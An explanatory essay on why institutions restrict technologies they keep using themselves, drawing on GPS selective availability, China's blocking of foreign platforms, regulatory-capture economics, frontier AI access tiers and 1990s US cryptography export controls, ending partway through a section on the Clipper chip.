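# When institutions restrict a technology and keep using it themselves

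## What does it mean to restrict a technology while using it?

Governments and companies sometimes limit who may use a technology while still using it themselves. For decades the United States restricted exports of strong encryption while its own agencies depended on it. It also sets conditions on what commercial satellite companies may photograph and sell, while running its own spy satellites. In 2025 and 2026, the leading artificial intelligence companies kept some models for their own staff and offered others only to customers they approved. Those who set such limits usually cite security. Critics tend to suspect that the limits also protect an advantage, and both motives can influence the same decision.

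An institution that restricts a technology while using it creates what can be called asymmetric access. The institution, public or private, is the gatekeeper that decides who may use the technology. It keeps using the technology itself but shuts out another group or leaves them with something worse.

If the institution that restricts a technology also stops using it, the restriction is a ban that binds everyone. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop or stockpile biological weapons, and the governments that drafted it bound themselves by the same rule. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly kept a large programme, which broke the ban and created a hidden asymmetry while it lasted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, by contrast, is unequal by design, because it recognises five nuclear-armed states and obliges its other members to stay without nuclear weapons.

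Keeping a product's design secret is also different from restricting its use. A soft-drink company that guards its recipe sells everyone the same drink, so outsiders don't know how to make it but can use it as freely as the company's own staff. The distinction is less clear for products still in development. A carmaker's engineers drive prototypes that nobody can buy, but few people would call that a restriction, because all the carmaker gets from the prototype is a better car to sell later. An unreleased product that does valuable work for its maker, such as an AI model that a company uses only in-house, starts to look like a case of asymmetric access.

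### A worked example: the Global Positioning System

The US military built and still runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), a set of satellites that numbered 24 in the 1990s. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite, and the distances from four satellites give its position and the exact time. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a tiny clock error causes a noticeable error in position.

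The designers of GPS expected the open civilian signal to be inherently less accurate than the encrypted military one, to about 100 metres rather than 10. Tests of the early satellites showed a much smaller gap. According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a report by the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the late 1970s then recommended limiting civilian accuracy to 300 to 500 metres. The Pentagon chose 500, eased this to 100 in 1983, and on 25 March 1990 switched on "selective availability", the mechanism that enforced the limit. It deliberately varied the satellites' clocks and could also make the satellites broadcast slightly false orbits. Military receivers held encryption keys that let them remove the errors.

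The National Research Council also published an error budget, from which anyone can work out the size of the handicap. Selective availability typically added 24.0 metres of error to each measured distance. The upper atmosphere added 7.0, natural clock and orbit errors 3.6, and three smaller sources 0.7, 1.5 and 1.2. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(24.0² + 7.0² + 3.6² + 0.7² + 1.5² + 1.2²) ≈ 25.3 metres

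The horizontal error for a civilian GPS user was about 101 metres. This figure is the range error multiplied by 2.0 for the typical arrangement of satellites, then by 2 again to cover about 95 percent of readings. Without the 24.0 metres of deliberately added range error, the same calculation gives 32.5 metres, so the deliberate part roughly tripled the user's error.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's 1996 radionavigation plan gave official accuracy figures of 100 metres for everybody and at least 22 metres for authorised users, both for 95 percent of readings. Authorised users were the US armed forces, federal agencies, and selected allied forces and governments. A circle with a radius of 100 metres has about twenty times the area of one with a radius of 22 metres, which gives some idea of how much more ground a civilian had to search.

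Civilians got around the deliberate error in GPS signals with a method called differential correction. A station at a precisely surveyed spot calculates its true distance to each satellite and compares that with the distance its receiver measures. If the measurement is 24 metres too long, the station radios users in the area to subtract 24 metres for that satellite, which removes the deliberate error along with most of the natural ones. According to the US Department of Transportation, this improved civilian accuracy from 100 metres to better than 7. The US Coast Guard began broadcasting its own corrections in January 1996, from 47 sites along the coasts and major rivers, with accuracy better than 10 metres in harbours.

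A fishing boat near a Coast Guard beacon could fix its position more accurately than the military's precise GPS service promised. The comparison slightly overstates the boat's advantage, since many receivers performed better than their official specification and soldiers could use corrections too. Still, one part of the government was paying to cancel what another part was doing. The National Research Council put the extra cost of a differential receiver at several hundred dollars, and private correction services also charged fees. Nothing in the method restricted it to friendly users.

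### Why the United States stopped degrading the signal

President Clinton ordered the Pentagon to set the degradation of civilian GPS signals to zero on 28 April 2000, and the errors it caused disappeared within a minute or two shortly after 04:00 Universal Time on 2 May. The US National Geodetic Survey's *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* plots positions from a station in Erlanger, Kentucky, where the radius containing 95 percent of them fell from 45.0 metres on 1 May to 6.3 metres on 3 May. Most users had poorer equipment and could expect errors of 10 to 20 metres.

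Clinton (2000) gave the public reasons on 1 May in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, citing transport safety, science and commerce, and threat assessments that foresaw minimal harm to national security. The military had also shown that it could deny GPS signals in one region at a time, so it no longer needed to degrade them worldwide. Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defense, told reporters at the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000) that this ability had set the timing, because the Pentagon would not give up selective availability until it had a tested way to counter an enemy's use of GPS. The decision also had commercial appeal. In the White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000), officials counted more than 4 million GPS users and expected the market to grow from $8 billion to over $16 billion in three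 years.

In a secret memo to Clinton, which the Clinton Presidential Library (2026) has since made public, national security adviser Samuel Berger and science adviser Neal Lane gave an additional reason that nobody volunteered at the time. After passing on the defense secretary's judgement that the degradation had "minimal military utility", they wrote that the decision might influence Europeans who were weighing whether to build their own navigation system, Galileo: "We hope to discourage Galileo's development." Three days later, a reporter asked whether rival systems had helped prod the decision. James Baker, head of the government's ocean and weather agency, answered that they were "not really a driver".

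Calling the public account false would overstate the case, because the memo rests mainly on the military assessment and Baker may never have seen it. But the president had read about a competitive motive that his officials then played down, and the trade press guessed at it anyway. *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (Aviation Today, 2000) reviewed theories about Europe, a radio conference and Vice President Gore's election campaign, and noted that hardly anyone had proposed the most mundane explanation, that a military study had found the feature useless. Europe went on to build Galileo even though the feature had been turned off.

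When Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of the civilian GPS signal in 2000, he told the Pentagon to do nothing that would prevent it from switching the degradation back on. Officials said in *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001) that the United States had no intent ever to use it again. In September 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature, which made the 2000 decision permanent, according to the official summary *Selective Availability*. The military still has an encrypted service with advantages over the open signal beyond accuracy, and the United States can still block the open signal around a battlefield.

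### A case outside the United States

China's treatment of foreign social media has the same three parts, arranged very differently. The government blocks Twitter (now X), YouTube, Google and Facebook with its "Great Firewall", while Chinese diplomats and state media have flocked to such platforms, as Taylor (2020) reported. This use is official policy, which Fan, Pan and Sheng, in *Strategies of Chinese State Media on Twitter* (2023), trace to the five-year plan for 2016 to 2020, which called for state outlets to use existing global platforms. By 2020 the broadcaster CGTN had over 14 million followers on Twitter and the news agency Xinhua had over 12.5 million. *Fanatic fans or fake followers?*, by University of Oxford researchers, counted more than 270 diplomatic accounts on platforms such as Twitter and Facebook.

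In January 2020 a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether this was fair. Spokesman Geng Shuang replied that China managed the internet according to its laws and that "the Chinese internet is open", as Hong Kong Free Press reported in *LOL China's informal confrontational Twitter diplomacy* (2020). He also likened his colleagues to other countries' diplomats, who use the same platforms to explain their policies, according to the Associated Press (2020). The comparison does not address the dispute, because most of those diplomats come from countries whose citizens can read and answer them.

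Here the government neither built nor owns the technology it restricts, and the people it shuts out are its own residents. It is controlling an audience, not guarding against an enemy who might use the technology to aim missiles. It leaves residents with domestic substitutes such as Weibo, whose operators monitor what users post.

### How access can be unequal

Two cases this different can be compared by asking the same questions about each. The obvious one is who may use the technology at all. China excludes the general public from platforms that its officials use, whereas GPS was open to everyone but some groups got a better version. Groups may also get access at different times. A satellite company may have to hold a sharp image for a day before selling it, and an AI company may use a model for months before customers see it. A gatekeeper can also limit what the technology is used for,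 as US rules did in the 1990s when they treated encryption for banking more leniently than encryption for general use.

Institutions also differ in how easily they can withdraw access. The Pentagon could adjust the error in the civilian signal at will, and had removed it during the Gulf War, so users who enjoyed the better signal had no claim to keep it. A program copied to someone's own disk is much harder to take back than a service that runs on the gatekeeper's computers. Finally, the inequality may be public or hidden. The US government published both GPS accuracies, so civilians knew what they were missing and could argue about it, which people can't do if they don't know a better version exists.

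### The vocabulary of the field

GPS is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military or harmful uses. So is encryption, since the same mathematics protects a bank transfer and a spy's report. The classic legal tool for restricting such technologies is the export control, a limit on sending goods, software or knowledge abroad or to foreign nationals. An export can take place without anything crossing a border. If an engineer in California shows controlled design files to a colleague who is in the country on a work visa, US law treats that as an export to the colleague's home country, called a deemed export. How well export controls work depends heavily on foreign availability, which is whether people can get the same thing from suppliers outside the gatekeeper's control. Galileo threatened to become such an alternative to GPS. Governments can also restrict satellite photography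 through shutter control, the power to order a licensed company to stop collecting or distributing images.

The AI industry has added its own terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so models lose the label as better ones appear. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. For example, a filter might block a question about making a pathogen more infectious, or redirect it to a weaker model. An access tier is a class of users who get a defined level of a model's abilities. Vetted security researchers, for instance, may face fewer filters than the public does. Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model, whether or not outsiders can use it.

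Two more terms concern the consequences. Power concentration means that fewer people or organizations hold a growing share of the ability to shape events. Power is legitimate when the people under it have good reason to accept it, and their obedience alone doesn't establish that. Sailors in the 1990s put up with a civilian GPS signal accurate only to about 100 metres because they had no way to change it, which doesn't show whether the policy of degrading the signal was legitimate.

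The table compares GPS with encryption, satellite imagery and frontier AI. The entries for imagery and AI describe common arrangements, but individual licences and companies vary.

| | GPS, 1990–2000 | Encryption, US rules of the 1990s | Commercial satellite imagery, US licences | Frontier AI, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Precise signal: US government and chosen allies. Open signal: everyone | Strong versions: anyone inside the US; most foreign buyers only with a licence | Customers who pass the seller's checks; the government also has its own satellites | Newest models: company staff. Some models: approved customers. Others: the public |
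| Quality | 22 m against 100 m | Shorter, weaker keys for export | Limits on sharpness | Weaker models or stricter safeguards for the public |
| Wait | None | Time for a licence review | Sometimes a day's delay | Often weeks or months; some models never come out |
| Purposes | Any | Easier terms for banking | Few limits | No dangerous uses; wider scope for some vetted users |
| Withdrawal | At any time | Hard once a copy is abroad | By shutter control | At any time, if the model runs on the company's servers |
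| Public or hidden | Public | Rules public, the government's own abilities secret | Rules partly public, spy satellites' abilities secret | Tiers mostly public, unreleased models often hidden |

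## Why do institutions restrict what they use themselves?

The secret memo on GPS gave President Clinton both a military and a commercial reason for the same decision. Security reasons for restricting a technology can be strong, but over the past half century economists have found grounds to be suspicious of such restrictions.

### The case from security

The most familiar reason is to keep a capability from an adversary. People who defend a restriction on this ground reject the charge of hypocrisy, because the restriction is meant to let the gatekeeper keep using the technology while its adversary goes without. For example, a government that wants to protect its own messages and read its enemies' messages needs strong codes at home and weak ones abroad. A restriction can help even if it only delays an enemy, since one who must spend five years building what he could have bought in a week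 is weaker for those five years. The argument fails if he can buy the same thing from another country. It also assumes that the gatekeeper's own use is benign, which people subject to it may dispute.

A gatekeeper may also want to give defenders a head start. If a researcher publishes a flaw in a widely used program as soon as they find it, attackers have the advantage, because they need only one unrepaired machine, while defenders have to write a repair, test it and install it everywhere. For this reason many researchers tell the program's maker first and the public later. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for such flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days before publishing. The same reasoning supports giving defenders first access to a tool that finds flaws automatically. The head start should end once the repairs are in place, but if the tool keeps finding new flaws, its owner has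 a reason to keep extending the delay.

Finally, institutions restrict some technologies because a few trained people do most of the good with them and a few malicious people do most of the harm. Only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Siberia, have international approval to hold smallpox virus. Vetting can keep out most malicious users and still admit most honest ones. If a million people apply, 1,000 of them malicious, a check that turns away 95 percent of the malicious and 10 percent of the honest admits 50 malicious users and 899,100 honest ones. Vetted users are also easier to hold to account, because they are identified, have records and can lose their licences. The weakness is that the institution doing the vetting usually trusts itself without having passed the check.

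### Regulation as a favour to industry

The sceptics' best-known text is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that industries as a rule acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in the article.

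A state can give an industry money, barriers against newcomers, curbs on competing products, or fixed prices. Stigler expected most industries to prefer barriers over money, because a cash subsidy attracts new firms that claim a share of it. He predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry.

One of Stigler's examples was the United States' quotas on oil imports, which the government justified as national defence and which cost consumers $5 billion or more a year. He reasoned that if the aim had been to secure a domestic supply for wartime, a tariff would have been more economical, because the Treasury would have received the profits that the quotas gave to oil refiners.

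Stigler's statistical evidence came from the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were starting to lose freight to the road. He expected states to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks, and where the roads were good. All three effects were in the expected direction. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks, where the effect of road quality was not statistically significant. The rules in Texas and Louisiana are more persuasive evidence than the regressions. Trucks in those states could carry 14,000 pounds if they served one railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and therefore competed with the train, a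 difference that road wear does not explain. Stigler also studied when states began to license occupations such as barbers and pharmacists, but conceded that those results were "not robust".

In Stigler's theory of regulation, an industry wants protection and a government supplies it. The theory fits an export control or licensing rule that happens to shelter domestic firms. It fits less well when an agency keeps a technology for its own use, because the agency is serving itself, or when a company restricts its own product, because there is no regulator to capture.

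### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission (Salop and Scheffman, 1983), offers a more direct theory for companies. It compares two ways to hurt a competitor. A firm that cuts its prices to drive out a rival loses money now in the hope of profits later, and a large firm loses it faster than its small rival. A dominant firm that raises its rival's costs can profit at once, even if the rival survives, because the rival then sells less and the dominant firm can raise its price or take more of the market. For instance, a compulsory product standard might shut out small firms while costing the dominant one almost nothing.

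The strategy pays when it raises the price the dominant firm can charge by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. With the firm's output held constant, the price rise is

price rise = c / (1 + d / ((1 − m) × s))

Here c is the increase in the small firms' cost of making one more unit, and m is the dominant firm's share of the market. When the price rises 1 percent, customers cut their purchases by d percent and small firms expand their output by s percent.

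Suppose a new rule costs small firms $10 a unit and the dominant firm $2. The dominant firm has 60 percent of the market, d is 1 and s is 2. The price rises by 10 / (1 + 1/0.8), or about $4.44, so the dominant firm gains about $2.44 on each unit. If customers were four times as sensitive to price (d = 4), the price would rise by only about $1.67 and the dominant firm would lose from the rule. A company therefore gains most from burdening its rivals when customers have few alternatives to the product.

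Salop and Scheffman illustrated their model with examples from antitrust law, but they did not measure how often firms behave this way. The examples include a practice closely resembling asymmetric access, in which a firm cuts its rivals off from something it continues to use. According to *Exclusion and Antitrust*, an article on the same theory, the aluminium producer Alcoa allegedly contracted with power companies in 1914 to withhold electricity from its rivals. Alcoa bought no power under these contracts.

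AI companies could do something similar with their own models. *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, an essay in the newsletter Big Technology, describes the commercial logic. A company far ahead of its competitors does best by selling access to its model at a high markup. If several companies are level, the profit lies in products built on the models. A company with a narrow lead may do best to keep its strongest model for itself and use it to build products that its customers, now its competitors, cannot match. It would lose most of its revenue from selling access to the model. This is a forecast based on incentives, and the essay acknowledges that such a move may seem unlikely. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, disavowed the idea, saying of the technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands," though this is the company's own account of its intentions.

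### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle explained how people can support the same rule for sincere or selfish reasons. In 1976 he joined a White House council that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but found that many already knew it, and that companies sometimes feared he would get a costly rule removed. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) compares support for such rules with support for American laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the bars are their competition. The two groups can support the same law without meeting or even liking each other.

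The bootleggers and Baptists theory predicts that a restriction will last longest when it has both a moral champion and a paying beneficiary, and that the beneficiary's influence will show in the restriction's details. Yandle (1999) writes in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that bootleggers "want to limit competition, not intake". They would therefore oppose a ban on Sunday drinking, even though it would serve the Baptists' stated aim better than closing the bars does.

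His main example is a 1977 American clean-air law that required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if the plant burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups mostly welcomed the law, and so did producers of high-sulphur coal in the East, whose customers no longer had a reason to switch to cleaner coal from the West. In another case, courts and agencies closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but lumber prices rose sharply and its profit for one quarter increased 81 percent.

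Yandle drew these cases from his own experience and from the news, and he chose the ones that fit, so they show that the pattern exists but not that it is typical. The owl case also shows that a company can profit from a rule without having caused it, since the restrictions followed a series of court decisions. The theory is still useful for understanding asymmetric access because the Baptist and the bootlegger can work for the same company. A company's safety staff may want to hold a model back because they fear misuse, while its sales staff are happy to have it to themselves.

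### Rulers who fear change

A government may care more about staying in power than about money, which economic theories treat as the gatekeeper's gain. In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that a ruler may block a technology that would make the country richer because, if he allowed it, he might lose office before he could tax the proceeds.

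In their model a ruling monopolist keeps power with probability q if he blocks a better technology and with a lower probability s if he lets it in. Holding power is worth T to him. The old technology earns him a profit P, while the new one, in a rival's hands, would yield tax revenue R if he is still in power. Blocking costs C. He blocks when

(q − s) × T + P − s × R > C

Suppose T = 100, P = 20, R = 30 and C = 10, which are again made-up numbers. If he stays in power with probability 0.9 when he blocks the technology and 0.5 when he lets it in, the left side is 40 + 20 − 15 = 45, and he blocks it. If he is certain to stay in power either way, the left side is 0 + 20 − 30 = −10, and he lets it in. In this example he blocks the technology because he fears losing power, and the lost profit from his old business is not enough on its own.

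Acemoglu and Robinson's evidence is historical. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 kilometres of railway and Germany 5,856, while the Russian empire had 501 and the Habsburg empire 1,357. The landed aristocracy in all four stood to lose economically from industry, but in Britain and Germany it expected to keep its political position. Emperor Francis I of Austria refused one railway plan "lest revolution might come into the country". Russia changed course after it lost the Crimean War and its rulers saw that backwardness left them open to attack. Other differences between these countries could explain some of the gap in railways, and Acemoglu and Robinson call their explanation of it speculative.

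Most of these rulers kept the technology from everyone, including themselves, which is a ban rather than asymmetric access. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, a longer treatment that Acemoglu and Robinson published in 2006, describes two cases that come closer. In the early nineteenth century, the Prussian state favoured industry with military uses and did little for the rest. Japan's rulers, alarmed by the arrival of American warships in 1853, industrialised quickly but left much of the work to a small group of wealthy families with close ties to the government. In both countries, the rulers gained strength from new technology while limiting who else could. Acemoglu and Robinson also conclude that rulers are unlikely to block change if they are very secure or face intense political competition. Those most likely to block it are firmly in power but could be weakened by the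 new technology.

### An illustration with numbers

In this invented example, a gatekeeper must decide whether to open a technology to outsiders. Open access would do 30 units of harm, 10 of them to the gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper restricts the technology, the excluded users lose 50 units of benefit, before subtracting what they would have paid for access. The gatekeeper gains 25 from being the only one with the technology, all at other people's expense, for example by taking business from them. It also loses 10 in sales, money the would-be buyers keep.

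The gatekeeper restricts because it gains 10 + 25 − 10 = 25, although society as a whole loses 20. If open access would instead do 90 units of harm, the gatekeeper still restricts, and society gains 40.

| Effect of restricting | Harm of 30 | Harm of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper: harm avoided | +10 | +30 |
| Gatekeeper: value of exclusivity | +25 | +25 |
| Gatekeeper: lost sales | −10 | −10 |
| **Gatekeeper's total** | **+25** | **+45** |
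| Others: harm avoided | +20 | +60 |
| Others: benefit lost | −50 | −50 |
| Others: payments saved | +10 | +10 |
| Others: losses to the exclusive user | −25 | −25 |
| **Others' total** | **−45** | **−5** |
| **Society's total** | **−20** | **+40** |

An observer who sees only the decision cannot tell these two situations apart, and complaints don't help, because outsiders as a group lose even when the restriction is worthwhile. The cases differ in how the gatekeeper would act without the 25 units from exclusivity. With a harm of 30 it would gain nothing from restricting (10 − 10 = 0), while with a harm of 90 it would still gain 20.

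Self-interest can also produce too little restriction. If open access did 60 units of harm, exclusivity were worth nothing and restricting meant 30 in lost sales, the gatekeeper would lose 10 by restricting and so would leave access open, even though society would be 10 better off with the restriction. A company that sells a dangerous product without restriction deserves as much scrutiny as one that holds it back.

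### Signs that help to tell the reasons apart

Stigler inferred the motive for a rule from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that almost any rule makes someone better off, so this method would find capture almost everywhere. They would diagnose capture only if an investigator can state what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry, and show that the industry intended and plausibly caused the move. Even a damning document may not meet this standard. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to keep the federal railway commission because its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have quoted this letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss note that it shows only what one man with a stake in the matter expected.

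Direct evidence of intent is rare while a restriction is in force, so outsiders usually have to rely on visible features, such as whether the limit is as narrow as the stated danger. A rule that halves a truck's load because the truck competes with a train, or requires sulphur scrubbers for low-sulphur coal, covers something other than the danger its supporters describe. But broad rules can have innocent causes. Yandle noticed that regulators like simple, uniform rules because they are easier to enforce and leave fewer chances for error. A gatekeeper may also not understand a danger well enough to know where to draw a narrower line.

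Another clue to an institution's motive is whether the limit ends when the danger does. A limit meant to give defenders a head start should have an end date or condition, and a gatekeeper that keeps finding new reasons for the same limit invites doubt. But persistence alone is weak evidence of self-interest. Large textile firms that had already met a costly cotton-dust standard stopped asking for changes to it, and the economist Kip Viscusi concluded that they valued it as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also survive because of inertia, because American institutions make repeal difficult, or because the public supports it.

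An institution that fears a technology should also worry about its own staff, who can steal it, misuse it or follow a bad order. Accepting outside checks on its own use is therefore a good sign that the fear is sincere, particularly if the checks are burdensome and the inspectors can report what they find. The World Health Organization, for example, inspects the two laboratories that are allowed to keep smallpox virus. A spy agency cannot open its files to the public, but it can answer to a court or to a legislative committee with security clearance, so the need for secrecy does not explain why an agency would refuse all outside checks.

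Finally, a limit that hits the gatekeeper's rivals hardest may be self-serving. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts a caution from the economist Sam Peltzman, who softened Stigler's theory, that rules can burden small firms more and may still do more good than harm. Proving that a drug is safe and effective costs a small firm proportionally more than a large one, and American banking rules passed in 2010 led many small banks to close. The evidence of self-interest is stronger if a gatekeeper turns down an equally safe rule that would spare its competitors, or if a company approves every careful customer except those who compete with it. This sign is harder to interpret for governments, because a restriction aimed at military adversaries is supposed to hit rivals. A limit that falls just as heavily on allies with competing industries is harder to explain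 by security alone.

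## How did governments control cryptography while relying on it?

Cryptography scrambles a message so that only someone who holds the right key, a secret number, can read it. Until the 1970s, governments and their contractors had strong cryptography almost to themselves. The two most important agencies here, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), protect their own governments' messages and also intercept and read other people's.

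### Why the agencies wanted weak codes abroad

An agency with these two jobs wants strong codes at home and weak ones elsewhere. In the Second World War, Allied codebreakers read German Enigma messages and Japanese diplomatic traffic. This worked only because the enemy trusted codes that the Allies could break. In peacetime, agencies also arranged for other governments to use weak codes. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and for decades the company sold rigged machines to foreign governments. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed this in 2020.

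*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) explains that even a code an agency can break causes it trouble if enough people use it. A listening station picks up far more than it can keep, so its equipment must select which messages to record within a fraction of a second. While few people encrypt, encryption itself marks a message as interesting. Once many people encrypt, even weakly, the recordings pile up faster than anyone can decrypt them. Diffie and Landau are critics of the controls. Diffie helped invent modern public cryptography, and both worked at the time for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that stood to gain from freer exports.

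### Codes on the list of weapons

In the 1970s the NSA tried to control cryptographic research. It wanted power like that which the Department of Energy claimed over nuclear weapons research, where an idea is secret from the moment someone has it. The NSA hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal restraints, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency for an opinion. The government then turned to controlling what companies could sell abroad.

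The US government controlled exports of cryptography through the Munitions List, a register of military goods that nobody may export without the State Department's permission. The list included cryptography along with tanks and missiles, and the department relied especially on the NSA's advice about cryptography. An exporter needed a separate licence for each sale, naming the product and the customer. Approval took weeks or months, often longer than a business would allow for buying a large computer system. Many manufacturers also sold through dealers and didn't know who the final customer was.

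The Commerce Department ran a milder system for dual-use goods, and its officials had to consider whether a product was available abroad. The munitions law had no such requirement, so officials applying it could refuse a sale they judged militarily unwise even when the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere.

Few people objected to this while armies and embassies were almost the only customers. It became a problem when computers began to exchange payments and records without a person at either end to recognise a voice. Officials tried to separate civilian codes from military ones by strength, but a code strong enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a top-secret message.

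No American law stopped people from using strong codes at home, and the government never seriously tried to get one passed. According to Diffie and Landau, the export rules had much of the same effect as such a law. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Building two versions of a product was expensive, the versions had to work together, and foreign customers would know that theirs was the weaker one. Many companies therefore sold a single weak version to everybody. Diffie and Landau conclude that by the 1990s the government was using the controls at least as much for their domestic effect as for their foreign one. Their account makes the domestic effect plausible, but they infer the government's intention and cite no document that states it.

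### What a key length means

In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed that products using either of two approved RSA algorithms would get quick export approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits.

A bit is a binary digit, 0 or 1, so a 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. If the code has no other weakness, an eavesdropper has to try the keys one by one, and each extra bit doubles the work. A 56-bit key is 16 bits longer, so it has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times as many possible values.

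In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil-liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine called Deep Crack to show how weak these keys were. The machine could test about 90 billion keys a second. It found a key for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's own 56-bit code for sensitive but unclassified information, in 56 hours after searching about a quarter of the possibilities. Deep Crack worked only on DES, but its speed gives a fair estimate of how quickly a similar machine could search keys of other lengths.

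| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 90 billion a second | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds | Exported software under the 1992 deal |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9.3 days | DES |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 6.5 years | International limit agreed in 1998 |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 426,000 years | The Clipper chip of 1993 |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years | What customers wanted by the late 1990s |

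On average a search succeeds halfway through, so the typical times are half of these.

An ordinary personal computer in 1992 needed about a month to break a 40-bit key, testing roughly 420,000 keys a second. That might be long enough to protect information that matters only briefly, but not a company's product plans or staff records. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit test message in three and a half hours using about 250 university workstations.

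The compromise didn't suit the NSA either. A machine as fast as Deep Crack needs about 6 seconds on average to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key, so it can read about 14,000 messages a day. That is enough to follow one suspect but far too few to search a continent's traffic, which is why Diffie and Landau doubt that 40-bit keys pleased anyone.

### What the agencies knew first

The history of DES made people suspicious of the government's advice on codes for two decades. The National Bureau of Standards asked for a public encryption standard in 1973, and IBM offered a design, which the NSA helped review. The version the government adopted in 1977 had a 56-bit key, down from 128 bits in an earlier IBM design, and nobody would explain how the designers had chosen the S-boxes, the tables that do most of the scrambling. Diffie and his Stanford colleague Martin Hellman estimated that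 a $20 million machine, which an intelligence agency could afford, could find any DES key in about a day. Other critics suspected that the tables contained a trapdoor.

In 1978, a US Senate committee investigating the Data Encryption Standard reported that the NSA had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was sufficient and had indirectly helped with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design. According to an internal NSA history, since declassified, the agency had wanted a 48-bit key and IBM a 64-bit key, and they compromised on 56 bits.

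Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a method called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker feeds a code many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and records how the scrambled versions differ. If some differences come out more often than chance allows, the pattern reveals parts of the key. The method broke several codes, but DES resisted it surprisingly well, and small changes to its S-boxes made it much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, a member of the original IBM team, explained that IBM had known about the attack in 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. After talking to the NSA, the company kept quiet, because explaining the design would have revealed a technique that worked against many other codes, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

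The critics were therefore wrong about the trapdoor, but they were right about the key, which the NSA had kept short enough for a rich government to search. The NSA had also helped make the code resistant to an attack the public didn't know about. It's hard to fault that as protection for American users, but foreign users of other codes stayed exposed for about sixteen years to an attack that IBM and the NSA could have described. Outsiders couldn't tell whether a secret was meant to protect or harm them, so they had no sound reason to trust either kind.

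Britain kept a bigger discovery secret, a way to exchange coded messages without first sharing a key. Until the 1970s, people had to share the key in advance, usually by courier. Around 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ showed that this was unnecessary in principle, and in 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method. In a small example of the idea, the recipient multiplies two primes, 3 and 11, and publishes the result, 33, along with an exponent, 3. To send the number 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The recipient also has a private exponent, 7, which is easy to calculate from the two primes. Raising 31 to the seventh power and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. Anyone can factor 33, but if the primes are about 300 digits long, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer factor their product in a practical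 time.

Diffie and Hellman published the principle of public-key cryptography in 1976. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found essentially the same method as Cocks, which became known as RSA after their initials. GCHQ kept its earlier work secret until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. It had a lead of about four years but made little use of it, partly because the computers of the time were too slow. The public inventors, who didn't know about GCHQ's work, made it possible to protect card payments between strangers on the internet.

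### A strong code with a spare key for the government

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed another way to keep its access, the Clipper chip for telephones. The chip used an 80-bit cipher designed by the NSA that was far stronger than DES. Each chip had its own built-in key, and the government would split a copy between two federal agencies. At the start of each call, the chip transmitted the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with a court order could get both parts of the chip's key, combine them and listen. The industry called this arrangement key escrow.

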